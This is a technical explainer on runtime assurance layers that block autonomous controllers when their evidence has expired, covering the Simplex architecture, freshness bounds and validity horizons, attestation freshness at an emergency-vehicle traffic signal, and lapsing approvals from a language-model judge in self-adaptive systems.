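# Runtime assurance that blocks an autonomous controller when its evidence has expired

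## What a runtime assurance layer does, and when evidence expires

Runtime assurance is a way to operate a machine that could do harm with a controller that nobody has fully verified. The controller might be a neural network, a program that keeps adjusting its own parameters, or a commercial autopilot whose source code the aircraft builder has never seen. A separate, simpler component, the assurance layer, allows or blocks the controller's proposed actions while the machine is running, and can substitute something safer. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists applications in road vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft, walking robots and robot arms.

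Each of these decisions rests on evidence: sensor readings, approvals, software integrity checks, predictions, and proofs that engineers made at design time. The evidence describes the world at some moment before the action takes effect, perhaps milliseconds before in a flight control loop, or days before where a person has to sign off. The evidence age is the time between producing the evidence and the action taking effect. If the evidence stops being valid during that time, a correctly programmed check can still release a wrong action, which engineers may call a stale action.

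### The Simplex architecture

Most runtime assurance follows a pattern called the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and others, and the guiding idea to a 2001 article by Lui Sha on "using simplicity to control complexity". According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the original purpose was to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and update control software while the machine kept running.

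The Simplex design has an unverified controller built for performance, a fallback that performs worse but whose behaviour engineers can verify, a monitor that reads the machine's state, and a switching rule. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) describe how these parts work together in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots. At a fixed interval, the monitor checks from the machine's state whether it could leave its safe region before the next check. If so, the fallback takes over at once and steers the machine into a smaller inner region, where the monitor can return command to the controller. Otherwise, the controller stays in command. They tested this in simulation and on real drones. Off-the-shelf flight software, tuned for speed, flew most of a patrol route well but overshot at high speed and cut through obstacles. The Simplex design allows that software to keep flying the easy stretches.

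The switch has to come early enough to prevent an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it would pass a test that checks only for collisions, but no brake can stop it in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state in which nothing bad has happened, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the machine can still avoid trouble given the limits of its brakes and motors. A car at distance x from a wall with maximum deceleration a is at the edge of the safe set when its speed is √(2ax), so the switch has to come before the car exceeds that speed.

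Engineers can compute the edge of the safe region in advance or at run time. Computing it in advance leaves little work for the onboard computer, but the calculation becomes intractable for complicated machines and tends to produce an overcautious answer. At run time, the system can simulate the future at every step. In an adaptive cruise control example from *RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023), the switching logic predicts the following car's path and picks the safety controller if that path comes within collision distance of the car ahead. Longer predictions are less accurate, and they take time to compute. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) warns that shifting proofs to run time can cause missed deadlines on embedded computers. The readings also age during the computation, which brings the evidence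 closer to expiring.

In the best-known deployed example, the controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. It projects the path of a recovery manoeuvre, and when that path meets the terrain plus a buffer, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds before the system recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

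Auto GCAS also deliberately acts late. Its developers measured when pilots felt that an aggressive recovery was due, and used the results to decide that an activation with less than 1.5 seconds to spare did not count as a nuisance. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots turn the system off. A false hold, which blocks an action that would have been acceptable, can therefore lead users to turn off the protection as well as interrupt the manoeuvre.

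### Where the safety argument sits

Commercial aviation requires evidence of safety against any failure more likely than roughly one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can flight-test a learned controller for that long, and it is often too complex for a rigorous proof. The monitor and fallback are much smaller. If engineers can show that these parts keep the machine safe whatever the controller proposes, the proof doesn't depend on how the controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof then gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't need to repeat it whenever they change the controller. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, apply the same reasoning to controllers that include large language or vision models. They describe the model as contributing capability while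 having only conditional authority over the machine.

This argument is strong, but it depends on assumptions. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) notes that splitting a system into a controller, a monitor and a fallback does not make them independent, since they may share sensors, power, processors or timing faults. Desai and colleagues state that they assume trusted state estimators, accurate within known bounds. If a camera freezes and keeps delivering its last picture, the controller steers by that picture and the monitor uses it to approve the controller's actions. Both may be working as designed. A proof about the switching rule does not protect against this failure, because it takes the state the monitor receives as given.

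The main aviation document on runtime assurance is ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, which mainly concerns uncrewed aircraft. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the traditional process of establishing every component's reliability before flight. The designer must surround the unverified "complex function" with an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain that these parts need the same level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed, so a safety-critical autopilot needs safety-critical monitoring software.

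F3269 has two nested limits. Crossing the outer one, the predefined bounds, counts as a failure of the whole system. The inner one is the trigger threshold, at which the recovery function takes over, and the gap between them has to leave room for detection, switching and recovery. The standard also confines operation to conditions that the designer has covered. In its notation,

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …),

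where each D_RF is the set of operating points at which some recovery function works and each D_M the set at which some monitor can detect misbehaviour. An aircraft with an excellent monitor and no usable recovery at low altitude has no coverage there.

Several requirements in the ASTM standard concern evidence. The designer must quantify the effect of latency from sensor input to the end of the recovery. The input manager must check all data for consistency, for instance by comparing independently measured variables against a known model of how they should vary together. It must also attach quality attributes, including update rate and latency, to the data it passes on. The standard sets no maximum age for a reading. That seems right for a standard meant to cover every size of drone, but it leaves the designer to choose the hardest number. ASTM also advises designers to specify an acceptable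 false alarm rate and not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for designing the controller properly.

### Veto, hold, modified action, handover

An assurance layer that finds something wrong has several responses available, and the choice matters more than the common word "block" suggests.

An assurance layer that vetoes individual actions is a gate. After a veto, the controller may immediately propose another action. Gates suit machines that can safely go without a new command, such as a press that stays still when the gate vetoes the command to start it. But a machine already in motion keeps following its last command, which rests on even older evidence. If a gate vetoes a command to slow a vehicle down, the vehicle continues at its old speed.

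A hold blocks the release of new actions until fresh evidence arrives or somebody decides what to do. It suits cases where the action is probably fine and the evidence is easy to renew. The process must be able to wait, and the rest of the evidence keeps aging during the hold.

A runtime assurance layer can modify the controller's command. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that choose the command closest to the controller's proposal that keeps the machine in its safe set. This correction is usually smoother than switching between controllers, which can happen repeatedly near the boundary of the safe set and wear out actuators. But the filter needs the boundary's location, so without evidence of an obstacle's position, it cannot find the smallest safe swerve around it. Cruder modifications, such as a speed cap, need less information and remain available for longer.

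Handover to the fallback removes the controller from command. Zheng and colleagues suggest restricting single actions for local violations and handing over when the assumptions behind the controller's authority fail. Expired evidence will often be a reason to hand over, because it undermines every action that depends on it. Some designs return command to the controller as soon as the alarm clears, while others latch and keep it out until a reset.

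The fallback also needs evidence, and it should need less than the controller does. Auto GCAS, for example, might roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground if the inertial navigation system is faulty. Its requirements therefore forbid an automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed, which leaves the pilot without its protection.

All of these responses have physical effects. In *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lotto, Brighente and Conti (2026) observe that people in office computing generally treat denying access as the cautious choice, but cutting off a suspicious device in a power grid may also remove measurements and controls that operators need. In their simulation of a standard 30-bus test grid, restricting command authority could itself cause physical harm. They propose graduated restrictions that let operators still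 see a doubtful sensor's readings while automatic control gives those readings less weight or none.

### Old, overtaken and contradictory evidence

The simplest way for evidence to expire is to get too old. The assurance layer compares the evidence's age with a freshness bound, the greatest age it accepts, and rejects anything older. This check requires trustworthy timestamps from the moment of observation, because a message that arrived a millisecond ago may carry a measurement taken ten seconds earlier.

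Recent evidence can also be wrong because the situation has changed. If someone opens a door 50 milliseconds after a sensor reports it closed, no reasonable freshness bound will catch the change. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) therefore treats elapsed time as just one condition. It also tests the current context and uses version numbers to detect whether a value has changed since the decision, though the version numbers cause false holds when the change was irrelevant. Cryptographic signatures do not solve the problem. Lotto and colleagues point out that signatures can establish who sent a measurement and that nobody altered it, but not that it is physically correct.

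Contradictory evidence is hard to act on because the conflict doesn't show which source to discard. Sometimes neither source is faulty. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 4 metres in 0.2 seconds, so two accurate position readings taken 0.2 seconds apart will differ by 4 metres. Research on real-time databases has long distinguished absolute consistency, which requires each value to be recent enough, from relative consistency, which requires values used together to come from nearly the same time. A layer that enforces only absolute consistency will treat some timing differences as faults.

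Agreement between sources can also mislead. *Before Agents Act* (He and Yu, 2026), a simulation study of software agents that manage cloud infrastructure, describes two monitoring services that report the same reassuring figure for a database because both get it from one stalled intermediary. Counting the services separately would make one stale reading look confirmed, so the method counts independent sources of failure instead.

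### Between the check and the act

Computer security researchers call the underlying problem "time of check to time of use". For example, a program correctly checks that a user may write to a file, but an attacker swaps the file before the write, so the program writes to the wrong one. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes the general mistake as accepting an upstream decision as sufficient without re-establishing the conditions that the later operation needs. A control system may have several successive gaps between check and use. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) distinguishes the times of verification, release, redemption (when the recipient uses the permission) and external effect, and notes that a correctly formed approval record does not prove that the state behind it is still current.

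Evidence can expire while other checks are still running. In an example from He and Yu, an agent wants to move a database to a backup server. It needs a map of the server cluster, which is valid for 30 seconds, a measurement of how far the backup lags behind, valid for 5, and confirmation that the failed server is isolated, valid for 10. The first two take 1.2 seconds each to obtain and the third takes 6. If the agent runs the checks in that order, the lag measurement is ready at 2.4 seconds and expires at 7.4, but the isolation check doesn't finish until 8.4, so the agent may not act even though all three checks passed. Starting the isolation check earlier and measuring the lag last, between 6.0 and 7.2 seconds, leaves all the evidence valid at 7.2. Across 1,200 simulated cases, a scheduler that worked forwards produced 440 plans with stale evidence, compared with 12 for He and Yu's scheduler.

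An assurance layer can reduce the risk of acting on expired evidence by checking the evidence as close to the action as possible. Software can sometimes combine the last check and the write into one indivisible step. In a physical system, some time always passes between the last check and the action, such as the time a brake's pads take to grip the disc, so the system has to allow a margin for that delay.

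### How old may a distance reading be?

Consider a robot that moves at constant speed v towards a fixed obstacle. A sensor measured the distance d. The robot brakes at rate a and must stop with a margin m to spare. While the reading ages by a time T, the robot covers vT, and braking then takes another v²/2a. It stops in time if

vT + v²/2a + m ≤ d,

so the greatest admissible age is

T = (d − m − v²/2a) / v.

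This age runs from the moment of measurement until the brakes begin to slow the robot, so it includes reaction time. With d = 4 m, m = 0.5 m and a = 2 m/s², a robot at 2 m/s needs 1 m to brake, which leaves 2.5 m of travel, or 1.25 seconds. At 3 m/s it needs 2.25 m to brake, which leaves 1.25 m, or about 0.42 seconds. Increasing the speed by 50% cuts the permissible age by two thirds, because the robot needs more room to stop and covers the remaining distance sooner.

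| Measured distance | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.25 s | 0.25 s | cannot stop in time |
| 4 m | 3.25 s | 1.25 s | 0.42 s |
| 8 m | 7.25 s | 3.25 s | 1.75 s |

With a fixed timeout of one second, this robot can stop safely from 2 m/s when the obstacle is 4 m away. At 3 m/s, it may travel 3 m on the old reading, begin braking with 1 m left, and hit the obstacle at about 2.2 m/s. Shortening the timeout to 0.42 seconds fixes that case, but it blocks a robot moving at 1 m/s whose reading would be good for another 2.8 seconds. It is still too long for a robot moving at 2 m/s with an obstacle 2 m away. A timeout short enough for the worst state produces false holds in nearly all the others. The alternative is a validity horizon, an estimate of how long a piece of evidence will remain good in the present situation, which the layer recalculates as speed and distance change.

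The layer's own delays come out of the same budget. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond. At 3 m/s and 4 m, a reading can then be at most about 0.12 seconds old when the layer examines it. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, reach a comparable result with a machine-checked proof for two drones flying towards each other. The drone under control dodges sideways with acceleration A to keep a separation D, and its fallback must take over while the distance between them still exceeds

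D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)),

where V is the maximum speed of each drone and τ the longest interval between samples. At 10 m/s, every extra tenth of a second between samples adds 2 m to that distance.

A validity horizon is reliable only if its assumptions hold. The 1.25 seconds available at 2 m/s and 4 m falls to 0.5 if the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, and to 0.75 if a wet floor halves the braking rate. On that floor, a robot moving at 3 m/s can't stop within 4 m, even with a fresh reading. The layer can also act before the evidence expires. Slowing from 3 m/s to 2 m/s while the obstacle is still 4 m away triples the time that a new distance reading stays usable, so a speed cap may keep the robot working where a fixed timeout would have stopped it.

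## A traffic signal that refuses old proof of integrity

Emergency vehicle preemption turns a traffic signal green for an approaching ambulance or fire engine and red for traffic that might cross its path. Cities have used it for decades. FHWA, the US federal highway agency, cites a drop in average delay from 7 seconds to 1 second per junction after installation, and a 71% fall in emergency vehicle crashes in St Paul, Minnesota. Wrongly refusing a request delays the crew by several seconds and leaves them to edge through a red light, while wrongly granting one gives a stranger control of the signals.

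Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, built a laboratory prototype of a junction that decides such requests. The vehicle and the junction exist only in the CARLA driving simulator, but the electronics are real. A small microcontroller serves as the vehicle's on-board unit, which proposes the action, and a Linux computer serves as the roadside unit, which acts as the gate. This setup let the researchers vary speed and distance while measuring how long real security hardware takes to respond.

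### How a computer proves what it is running

For every request, the roadside unit compares the vehicle's hardware address and firmware fingerprint with a table of registered units. It then looks up whether its own software is intact, because an attacker who had altered the roadside unit could make it grant any request.

The second check uses remote attestation, in which a computer produces signed evidence of the software it is running and a verifier compares that evidence with a policy. Here, Linux records cryptographic fingerprints of files, and a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) signs a summary of the record. An open-source program called Keylime collects this evidence, compares it with the approved values and stores a verdict. In the prototype, Keylime repeats this every 2 seconds and treats the source of the evidence as unresponsive after a gap of more than 10 seconds.

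A request can arrive at any point in that cycle, so the latest proof may be 2 seconds old, or 10 in the worst case, and someone may have altered a file since it was made. At 110 km/h, a vehicle covers 61 m in 2 seconds and 306 m in 10. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the reference document on attestation from the internet's main standards body, leaves the age limit for such proofs to local policy. Nikou and colleagues derive their limit from the vehicle's speed and distance.

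### Two margins and four outcomes

The calculation uses three moments: t_a, when the roadside unit produced the proof; t_r, when the vehicle made its request; and t_d, when the roadside unit decides. A vehicle at distance d and speed v arrives in D = d/v seconds, which is the time budget for the decision. The response margin is the part of that budget left over:

response margin = D − (t_d − t_r).

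The freshness margin compares the age of the proof at the decision with the freshness bound F:

freshness margin = F − (t_d − t_a).

For a vehicle 100 m away travelling at 80 km/h, D is 4.5 seconds. If the decision takes 0.5 seconds, the response margin is 4 seconds. If the proof is 1.5 seconds old when the request arrives and F is also 4.5 seconds, the freshness margin is 2.5 seconds. The rule permits the action only if the integrity checks pass and neither margin is negative.

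| Outcome | Cause | Where an operator would look |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | All three conditions hold | Nowhere |
| Deny: integrity | Unregistered vehicle unit, or altered file on the roadside unit | Possible tampering |
| Deny: stale | Good proof, but too old by the time of the decision | Interval between proofs |
| Deny: late | Good and recent proof, but the decision missed the budget | Network and software delays |

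If more than one condition fails, the rule reports integrity first, then staleness, then lateness.

A yes-or-no gate gives the same refusal for a hacked roadside unit and a slow network, which need different repairs. It also misses stale evidence, because it permits the action whenever the last stored verdict is a pass. The separate labels still need some interpretation. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes an experiment in which unexpected operating system updates caused attestation failures on systems like this one, so an operator who gets an integrity refusal should check the update log before assuming an attack.

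The researchers tested both integrity cases on the hardware. The roadside unit refused an unregistered vehicle unit, and it refused a registered one after they altered a protected file on the roadside unit. The original yes-or-no gate produced those refusals, and the researchers later applied the four-outcome rule to the recorded verdicts. They derived the stale outcome from the timing rather than testing it separately.

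### The minimum trigger distance

In their evaluation, Nikou and colleagues set F equal to D, so a proof can't be older than the time the vehicle had left when it made the request. They call this a conservative policy choice and accept that a fixed limit would be equally legitimate.

Let T be the interval between proofs and φ the fraction of it that has elapsed when the request arrives. The proof is then φT old at the request and φT + L old at the decision, where L is the decision delay. The rule permits the action if

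φT + L ≤ d/v.

The delay varies from one request to the next. In 50 trials without extra network traffic, the median was 420 milliseconds and the 95th percentile, Q, was 559. If the condition has to hold for 95% of the measured delays, the minimum trigger distance is

d = v(Q + φT).

| Age of the proof at the request | 50 km/h | 80 km/h | 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh (φ = 0) | 8 m | 12 m | 17 m |
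| Half an interval, T = 2 s | 22 m | 35 m | 48 m |
| Full interval, T = 2 s | 36 m | 57 m | 78 m |
| Full interval, T = 10 s | 147 m | 235 m | 323 m |

At 110 km/h, a vehicle travels 17 m during the decision delay and up to another 61 m or 306 m while waiting for the next proof, depending on the interval between proofs.

Real installations have more room than the smaller figures suggest. *Emergency Vehicle Preemption Strategies using Machine Learning to Optimize Traffic Operations* (Roy, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,000 feet (305 m) before the stop line as a common limit for conventional triggers. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) also puts most deployed detection a few hundred metres upstream. A 78 m requirement fits within that range, but 323 m slightly exceeds the 305 m limit.

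But d/v overstates the time available, because the junction must also stop the cross traffic. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, forbids preemption from shortening the yellow light, which should last 3 to 6 seconds. It also requires the vehicle's transmitter to have enough range for the yellow and any red clearance period to finish before the vehicle arrives. If those take 5 seconds in total, a vehicle at 110 km/h needs another 153 m. The worst-case distance becomes 231 m with proofs every 2 seconds and 475 m with proofs every 10 seconds. For a trigger at 305 m, the longest workable interval between proofs is about 4.4 seconds.

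### What a longer interval costs

Nikou and colleagues also applied the rule to 60 operating points, which combined trigger distances of 20, 50, 100 and 150 m, speeds of 50, 80 and 110 km/h, and five values of φ from 0 to 1. They counted a point as feasible if at least 95% of the measured delays satisfied the rule there.

These counts include requests made at favourable moments in the cycle, which an ambulance driver can't choose. For an ambulance 50 m away travelling at 110 km/h, with T = 2 seconds, the rule would normally permit a request in the first half of the interval and refuse an identical one near the end. The last column below therefore counts the combinations of distance and speed that work whenever the request arrives, by applying the distance formula at φ = 1.

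| Interval T | Feasible points, of 60 | Distance and speed combinations that always work, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 54 | 10 |
| 1 s | 52 | 9 |
| 2 s | 46 | 7 |
| 5 s | 35 | 3 |
| 10 s | 24 | 1 |

With T = 2 seconds, all 14 infeasible points have triggers at 20 or 50 m, much closer than the usual placement. The 2-second setting therefore looks adequate for ordinary preemption, even allowing for the yellow light. With T = 10 seconds, only a vehicle at 50 km/h with a trigger at 150 m can rely on an answer, even without that allowance.

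Slower decisions have an effect comparable to that of a longer interval T. With T at 2 seconds, multiplying every measured delay by five reduces the feasible points from 46 to 27, a loss of 19. Lengthening T from 2 to 10 seconds removes 22. Shortening the delay may require new hardware or a better network, whereas the interval is an ordinary configuration setting in Keylime. The comparison is somewhat biased towards short intervals because it changes T in the formula but keeps the measured delays fixed, which leaves out any slowdown from producing proofs more often.

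### Late decisions labelled as stale

Setting F equal to D can cause a late decision to be reported as a stale proof. Suppose a vehicle is 1 second from the junction and the roadside unit takes 1.2 seconds to decide. The proof was 0.1 seconds old at the request, so it is 1.3 seconds old at the decision. That exceeds the freshness bound of 1 second, and the rule reports staleness before lateness, so the operator sees "stale". Shortening the interval between proofs, the natural response, wouldn't help, because even a proof from the moment of the request would be 1.2 seconds old by the decision.

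The same thing happens whenever the proof predates the request and F is no longer than D. For a late decision,

t_d − t_a ≥ t_d − t_r > D ≥ F.

A decision is late when its delay exceeds the budget. The proof is at least as old as that delay, and the budget is at least as long as the freshness bound, so every late decision also fails the freshness test and the "late" label never appears.

When the freshness bound F is longer than the budget, the rule can label a late decision as late. With F at 3 seconds, it would do so for the decision in the example. But the budget changes with every approach, so the same bound would let the rule identify lateness for a vehicle 2 seconds away but not for one 4 seconds away. Requesting a new proof when the vehicle asks for priority also solves the labelling problem, because the proof then starts aging after the request, but the decision has to wait for that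 proof. A simpler remedy is to log both margins with every refusal, since the information is lost only because the rule reduces two failures to one label.

In the prototype trials without extra network traffic, every decision met its time budget. The slowest took 624 milliseconds, and the tightest budget, for a vehicle with a 20 m trigger at 110 km/h, was about 655 milliseconds. When the researchers flooded the network with roughly 17,000 messages a second, the slowest decision took 656 milliseconds, just over that budget. They ran only seven trials under this load, enough to show that congestion slows decisions but not to estimate by how much.

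This matters for security as well as maintenance. An attacker who can't forge a proof might still deny ambulances their green lights by flooding the channel. Nikou and colleagues did not try this attack. If it succeeded under their choice of F, the operator would see a series of stale proofs and might spend time adjusting the wrong setting.

### A verifier on the computer it judges

The distances come from only 50 trials, so the slowest few determine the 95th percentile. Even 50 successes out of 50 would not establish a 95% success rate with the usual confidence, because a system with exactly that rate would produce that result about 8% of the time. The simulated vehicle also approaches at constant speed, and the messages travel over an ordinary computer network, whereas a real vehicle would use radio. The formula could be used at another junction, but Q would have to be measured there.

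A more serious weakness of the integrity check is that the program that reports the measurements, the verifier that checks them and the software that acts on the result all run on the same roadside computer. An attacker who took over that computer could suppress a failed result before it reached the decision software. The TPM would still protect the signed record, but it cannot make compromised software act on it. The tampering test therefore shows that the system detects an altered file when its decision software is uncompromised, but not that a compromised roadside unit would be unable to grant a request.

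*rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026), which tests integrity checks on mobile network software, also warns that a compromised monitor would invalidate its results. The example deployment in Keylime's *Attestation Security* has a separate verifier, and Nikou and colleagues propose moving theirs to another host. Alternatively, the signal controller could obtain the verdict independently and refuse to change the lights without it.

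The check on the vehicle is even weaker. An attacker can copy a hardware address, and altered firmware can report the expected fingerprint. Nikou and colleagues therefore treat a match as evidence of registration, not as cryptographic proof of identity. They exclude copied credentials from the attacks they consider.

### Evidence age when clocks disagree

Moving the verifier to another computer introduces a second clock. The prototype largely avoids this problem because the researchers measured every delay except the age of the proof, φ, with a single clock. Keylime exposes the timestamp only to the second, so they calculated φ from the interval instead of measuring it for each request.

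Li and Wang (2026), in *TWS-V*, a method for checking the evidence behind the actions of software agents and robots, give a cautious way to handle uncertain times. They treat each time as a range and calculate the greatest possible age:

maximum age = latest possible dispatch time − earliest possible observation time.

Suppose a proof carries a timestamp of 12:00:05 with the fraction of a second dropped. The verifier's clock may differ from the roadside unit's by up to 0.2 seconds, so the verifier recorded the proof between 4.8 and 6.2 seconds past noon by the roadside unit's clock. If the command goes out between 6.4 and 6.5 seconds past noon, the proof could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.7 seconds old, and the gate must use 1.7. A vehicle at 110 km/h travels 46 m in the 1.5 seconds of uncertainty.

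The examples in the IETF document are more permissive, with a threshold large enough to cover the greatest permitted clock difference. If the clocks can differ by s seconds and the gate adds s to an intended limit B, evidence as old as B + 2s can pass. Li and Wang's rule keeps the true age within B, but it can reject evidence that is only slightly older than B − 2s. At a junction, each of these false holds would delay an ambulance by a few seconds, and more precise timestamps would prevent many of them.

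Calculating the age requires a known limit on the difference between the clocks. Without one, Li and Wang leave the age unknown instead of assuming the clocks agree. In 24 replays of recorded robot actions, their check admitted the six fresh, correctly matched proposals and blocked the twelve in which Li and Wang had planted an excessive age or substituted a different action. It also withheld six that lacked a dispatch time.

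A verifier can avoid comparing clocks by sending an unpredictable number, called a nonce, for the other computer to sign along with its evidence. The signature must be newer than the nonce, so the verifier can use its own clock to set an upper limit on the signature's age. This requires an extra round trip, and the IETF warns that the signed values may be much older than the signature.

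## Approvals that lapse before an adaptive system acts on them

The junction needed recent proof that its software was intact. That software rarely changes, but other approvals depend on conditions that change all the time. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studies approvals in self-adaptive systems, which monitor themselves and adjust their settings as conditions change. The controller proposes a change, and a language model acting as a judge approves or rejects it based on recent readings. The system keeps running while the judge works, so a correct approval can become outdated even if no one attacks the system.

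All their results come from simulators. They examine DeltaIoT most closely, which has a physical counterpart on a KU Leuven campus in Belgium. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) describes that physical network. Battery-powered wireless sensors relay packets to a gateway through their neighbours, and the controller sets each sensor's transmission power and how it splits its packets among those neighbours. Higher power loses fewer packets but drains the batteries faster. Weather and nearby Wi-Fi keep changing which setting is best, and a network of 15 sensors has 216 possible settings.

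### Replaying an action against later readings

To measure how often approvals lapse, Shraga and colleagues record a simulator run and take one proposed action from it. They use a fixed rule, called the reference checker, to determine whether the action is acceptable given the readings at that moment. They then apply the rule to the same action using the readings from eight control steps later. They use the checker only to measure results, and it would not be part of a working system.

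They do this in five simulators, each with a limit on one main reading. In DeltaIoT, packet loss may not exceed 0.10. SimDex assigns jobs to servers and limits the average delay. mRUBiS, an online marketplace that repairs its own components, must keep a utility score above a minimum. The other two are SimTune, which tunes simulations of cloud computing, and Switch, which switches between image-recognition models as the load varies.

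After eight steps, the verdict had changed for 5.3% of proposals in SimDex and 48.4% in DeltaIoT. These figures include actions that became acceptable as well as those that stopped being acceptable. In mRUBiS, the rate rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, as expected if evidence becomes outdated gradually. In DeltaIoT and SimTune, the rate was already near 48% after one step, close to the 50% that coin-toss verdicts would produce at any delay, and it hardly changed after that. Shortening the judge's delay from eight steps to one would therefore barely reduce the rate of changed verdicts in those two simulators.

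Shraga and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the replay. The later readings come from the recorded run, not from one in which the system delayed or rejected the action. For example, if the controller raised the transmission power immediately in the recording, the readings eight steps later may already include the benefit.

### How long eight steps last

Shraga and colleagues convert the delay between observation and action into steps by dividing it by the control period and rounding up. A 2-second delay in a system that acts every 0.25 seconds gives eight steps.

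Current language models can take much longer. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, had models play video games that kept running while the models decided what to do. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, which would be 76 steps at that control period. A faster model called Jev took about half a second, or three steps. With the games paused for each decision, GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in five of six games. With the games running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev 13.51. These models were choosing actions, not approving them, but the trade-off probably applies to judges too. A more capable judge may make fewer mistakes and still deliver more approvals too late.

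A sensor network is much less demanding. Weyns and Iftikhar give an example configuration of DeltaIoT with a 9.5-minute cycle, so even a judge that takes 19 seconds would finish within one cycle, and eight cycles would take over an hour. If a simulator step corresponds to such a cycle, the eight-step test is far too harsh for this network, and the one-step result is the relevant one. Even that result is pessimistic, because it rounds a 19-second delay up to 9.5 minutes.

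### The Freshness-Bounded Shield

Shraga and colleagues propose a gate called the Freshness-Bounded Shield, which gives each approval its own validity horizon. It needs one reading z with a known limit θ. Where the reading must stay below the limit, the margin is m = θ − z, and the horizon in control steps is

horizon = m / (recent change per step).

The recent change is a running average of how much the reading has moved, in either direction. At each step, the newest movement contributes 10% and the previous average 90%:

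new average = 0.1 × |latest change| + 0.9 × old average.

The shield also sets a maximum horizon and a minimum rate of change, so that an unchanging reading doesn't produce an unlimited horizon. It passes an approved action if the margin is positive and the approval is no older than the horizon, rounded down to whole steps. Otherwise the system applies its fallback.

Suppose packet loss is 0.06 and the limit is 0.10, which leaves a margin of 0.04. If the reading has recently changed by 0.004 per step, the horizon is 10 steps, and an approval 8 steps old passes. If it has changed by 0.008 per step, the horizon is 5 steps, and the shield blocks the same approval. The table gives the horizon for other readings, before any maximum applies.

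| Packet loss when checked | Change of 0.002 per step | 0.004 per step | 0.008 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.06 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.09 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The shield passes five of these nine cases when the approvals are 8 steps old. A fixed deadline, or freshness bound, of 8 steps or longer passes all nine, and a shorter one passes none.

Fixed deadlines are nevertheless the standard method in real-time databases. Kang (2024), in *Limitations of Validity Intervals in Data Freshness Management*, objects that they ignore how much the data changes. Kang also points out that if fetching and analysing a reading takes longer than the reading remains valid, the system has to start again, possibly for ever. A judge that needs eight steps can't meet a five-step deadline, however often the system retries.

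An estimated horizon can have the same problem. If packet loss stays near 0.06 and changes by 0.008 per step, each new approval from that judge will also arrive after its horizon has passed. The system therefore needs a fallback that remains acceptable for some time, and Shraga and colleagues warn that holding the last action is not inherently safe.

### Fewer expired approvals, and their price

In the main experiment, the reference checker supplied the approvals, so every approval was correct when given and any later failure was due to the delay. Shraga and colleagues ran each method 30 times per simulator, except on SimDex, where they ran it 60 times. They compared the shield with no gate and with two simpler rules, one using only the margin and the other only the recent change. The table shows the percentage of passed actions that were no longer acceptable eight steps later.

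| Rule | DeltaIoT | SimTune | mRUBiS | Switch | SimDex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 24.0 | 24.7 | 13.8 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Recent change only | 23.9 | 24.0 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Margin only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shield | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The shield cut the rate of expired approvals from 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8%. The margin-only rule had an even lower rate, but a rule can reach zero by blocking nearly everything. Comparing the two therefore also requires measuring how much useful work each allows, which Shraga and colleagues did only in DeltaIoT.

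| Rule in DeltaIoT | Expired approvals | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 24.0% | −960 |
| Shield | 0.0% | −960 |
| Recent change only | 23.9% | −965 |
| Margin only | 0.0% | −1050 |
| Fixed deadline | not reported | −1200 |

The fixed deadline's poor score is limited evidence against deadlines, because every approval in this experiment was eight steps old. A deadline of eight steps or more would have let them all through and scored the same as no gate. The score instead fell to −1200, roughly what the system earns on its fallback alone, so the deadline evidently blocked every approval. A real judge's response time varies, and a deadline might then usefully separate quick approvals from slow ones, which this experiment couldn't test.

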